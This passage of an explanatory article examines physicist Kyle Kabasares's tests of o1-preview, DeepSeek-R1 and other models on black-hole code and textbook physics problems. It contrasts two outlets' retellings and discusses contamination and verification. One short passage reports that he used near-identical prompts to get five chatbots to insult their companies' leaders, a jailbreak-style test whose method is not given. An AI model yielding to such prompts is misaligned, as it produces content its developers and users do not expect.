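Other evidence in the same issue of AINews was less clear. Hotz called o1-preview the first model capable of programming at all, and Aider users found o1 better than rival models at fixing bugs. But on one user's small benchmark, o1-preview scored about the same as Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Another user pointed to OpenAI's own figures for SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, on which o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o. The newsletter used o1-preview to summarise the chat groups' discussions, and the summary included the words "Impress and Disappoint in Equal Measure" about the o1 models. Kabasares's story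 probably spread in part because an account of a physicist seeing most of a year's work redone in an hour is much easier to retell than a set of conflicting scores.

The video also led to an undated interview on Humanity Unchained, a podcast hosted by Julia McCoy and Jeff Joyce. The chapter on Kabasares's viral experience lasts 34 seconds, and the one on his PhD work lasts seven minutes. The hosts then spent twenty minutes discussing with him the future of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. They also discussed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions and the use of AI in healthcare. The programme's summary describes Kabasares's outlook as hopeful.

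### Alex and the NASA physicist

The posts by AI/ML API and Astana Hub, both undated, tell what is almost certainly the same story and draw opposite conclusions from it.

| Detail | AI/ML API | Astana Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it | "Alex", a PhD student | Kyle Kabasares, a NASA physicist |
| Time by hand | 10 months | About 10 months |
| Time with the model | One hour | 60 minutes |
| Number of prompts | Left out | Six |
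| Methods section as input | Included | Left out |
| Synthetic data | A bonus from the model | The reason it was so fast |
| Need for other software | Left out | Included |
| Conclusion | Readers can give up repetitive coding | AI cannot replace a specialist |

The two posts agree on the times, but this is weak confirmation, because both figures probably go back to Kabasares himself.

AI/ML API never mentions Kabasares. In its version, Alex is still struggling with the code and wonders whether he will ever finish until o1-preview solves the problem. Kabasares had a working program and a finished PhD before the model existed. The change makes the result seem more impressive than it was by implying that o1-preview solved a problem nobody had solved, when Kabasares's test repeated work that he and his colleagues had already published.

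The post says the model made pictures that would have taken days to make by hand. The only shortcoming it mentions is that some areas needed "additional fine-tuning", and it does not say which. It ends by inviting readers to sign up for the company's service.

Astana Hub's post keeps Kabasares's name and the caveats, but it begins by saying that a NASA physicist used AI in scientific work. His NASA job had nothing to do with black holes, and the session was an experiment for YouTube. The English version is a software translation of Astana Hub's Russian retelling of remarks Kabasares made to reporters, and it spells his surname sometimes with a C and sometimes with a K.

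The two posts differ most over the synthetic data, and Astana Hub's version is much closer to what the session can support.

Astana Hub's post goes too far in the other direction, concluding that the episode "proves once again" that AI cannot replace a real specialist. It attributes a narrower view to Kabasares, that the generated code could serve as a basis but needed improvement. One session with one model could not settle whether AI can replace specialists, and later AI agents can run their own code, which o1-preview could not.

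Neither post raises the possibility that the model had seen the paper or similar code in training.

### Three problems from Jackson

A second test spread along with the first. In a separate part of its post, AI/ML API reports that o1-preview solved three problems from John David Jackson's *Classical Electrodynamics* in minutes. The book is a standard graduate text on electricity and magnetism, known for hard problems that, according to the post, can take graduate students up to two weeks. The post doesn't attribute this test to anyone, including Alex, but it was probably Kabasares's companion experiment.

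The post does not explain how the three problems were chosen or how the answers were checked, and both matter more than the speed. Students have worked through Jackson for decades, and many have put their solutions online, so the training data for a model trained on much of the web probably includes several worked answers to the better-known problems. Many of the problems also begin with "show that" and state the result. A model given the result can produce a derivation that reaches it through a wrong step, so a marker has to read every line. A correct final answer is better evidence when the problem asks for an unknown quantity.

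According to the post, the model also adjusted its approach "when necessary". It could have done so after detecting a mistake by itself or after the tester pointed one out. Only the first would show that the model can work through such a problem alone.

The two-week comparison has the same weakness as the ten-month one. Graduate students spend much of that time learning the subject, which is why lecturers set the problems.

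### Later tests of reasoning models

By early 2025, Kabasares was testing new models almost as fast as companies released them. A listing of his channel shows 21 videos between 14 January and 18 February, 18 of them about AI. The other three are two charity streams for victims of the Los Angeles wildfires and a video about a book he had bought. This was a considerable change for a channel that he describes as offering physics problems, comedy sketches and video games.

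On 28 January, Kabasares posted a video of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, solving a graduate electrodynamics problem. Three days later, he followed it with a better-documented test, *DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI o1-Pro Solve an Astrophysics Problem* (Kabasares, 2025). He gave R1 and o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing, a modified problem from a textbook by the physicist Steven Weinberg. The change made a memorised answer less useful, and he published the prompt.

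The problem concerns a cloud of gas whose density falls off with distance from the centre as $\rho = k/r$, where $k$ is a constant. The ratio of pressure to density is the same everywhere and equals $v_s^2$. The first question asks for the radius of the smallest sphere that will collapse under its own gravity. The second asks for the sphere's kinetic and gravitational energy, as a check that they satisfy the virial theorem. (The prompt has "viral theorem", a slip that evidently did no harm.)

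The virial theorem says that in a balanced cloud, twice the kinetic energy $K$ plus the gravitational energy $W$ equals zero, if the pressure of the gas outside is ignored. A sphere of radius $R$ contains a mass of $2\pi k R^2$, which gives

$$K = 3\pi k v_s^2 R^2, \qquad W = -\frac{8\pi^2}{3}\,G k^2 R^3$$

Gravity grows as the cube of the radius and the kinetic energy only as the square, so gravity wins in any sphere larger than

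$$R = \frac{9 v_s^2}{4\pi G k}$$

At that radius $W$ is exactly $-2K$, as the second question requires.

The second question also helps the solver with the first. A solver could reasonably take "collapse" to begin where gravity on a thin layer of gas first exceeds the outward push of the pressure, but that gives a radius 4.5 times smaller, which fails the virial check. Because the prompt names the theorem, the model can tell which method to use and test its answer before replying.

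Kabasares reported that both models got both final answers right and that he was very impressed. This result is easier to trust than a report that code ran, because the problem has a definite answer that anyone can derive. It is less informative about research, because the whole calculation fits on a page and the prompt, unlike a methods section, supplies everything the solver needs. A single problem that both models solve also can't show which of them is better.

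The video was far from a mass hit. An undated listing gives it 8,140 views and the channel 16,500 subscribers.

In February 2025, Kabasares began testing "deep research" tools, which search the web for several minutes and then write a long report. He asked OpenAI's and Google's versions to write about his PhD topic, and later did the same with Perplexity's. He also tried OpenAI's tool on five research questions of his own. He titled one video "OpenAI's Deep Research Is Actually Good, But Google's Is..."

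In these tests, as in the September one, Kabasares knew the subject well enough to catch errors that most viewers would miss. But the tools could read the web, where his dissertation and papers are available. A good report would show that a tool can find and summarise the literature on measuring black holes, which is useful, but not that it could make such a measurement.

Some of his experiments had nothing to do with physics. In a post from around May 2025, Kabasares wrote that nearly the same set of prompts had got ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Copilot to insult the heads of their own companies. He asked whether viewers wanted to see how he did it.

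### The view from outside AI research

Kabasares also kept up with black hole research, and in April 2025 he recommended two new papers by former colleagues. One used the motions of stars to measure the mass of the black hole in the galaxy NGC 315. The result was three billion solar masses, notably more than an earlier measurement from carbon monoxide gas, the kind his own program makes. He wrote that the work made him miss the field "just a little bit".

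He had also been planning to return to teaching. About a month earlier, he had asked viewers to vote on a topic for a series of 10 to 20 long videos on physics or mathematics. He planned to model the series on a neural networks course by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

In the autumn of 2025, Kabasares marked the anniversary of the two videos that had changed his channel. One was presumably the PhD code session, and the other may well have been the Jackson test. He had made YouTube videos on and off since 2008 and had never expected such an audience or the opportunities it brought. He had uploaded nothing for a month because he was busy at work. Around the same time, he attended OpenAI's developer conference, DevDay, and recorded a video diary there.

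The anniversary post has a less confident tone than the story that made him known. "AI is here to stay", he wrote, but he sometimes wondered whether his voice in the field "even really matters". He said he was not a full-time AI researcher and struggled to keep up with new technology.

Keeping up is hard for someone who tests models in his spare time. But the September session was interesting largely because Kabasares came from outside AI research. Few full-time AI researchers could have judged a program for measuring the masses of black holes. In the same post, he said he wanted to put more effort into education and make videos that leave the world "a little safer and smarter".
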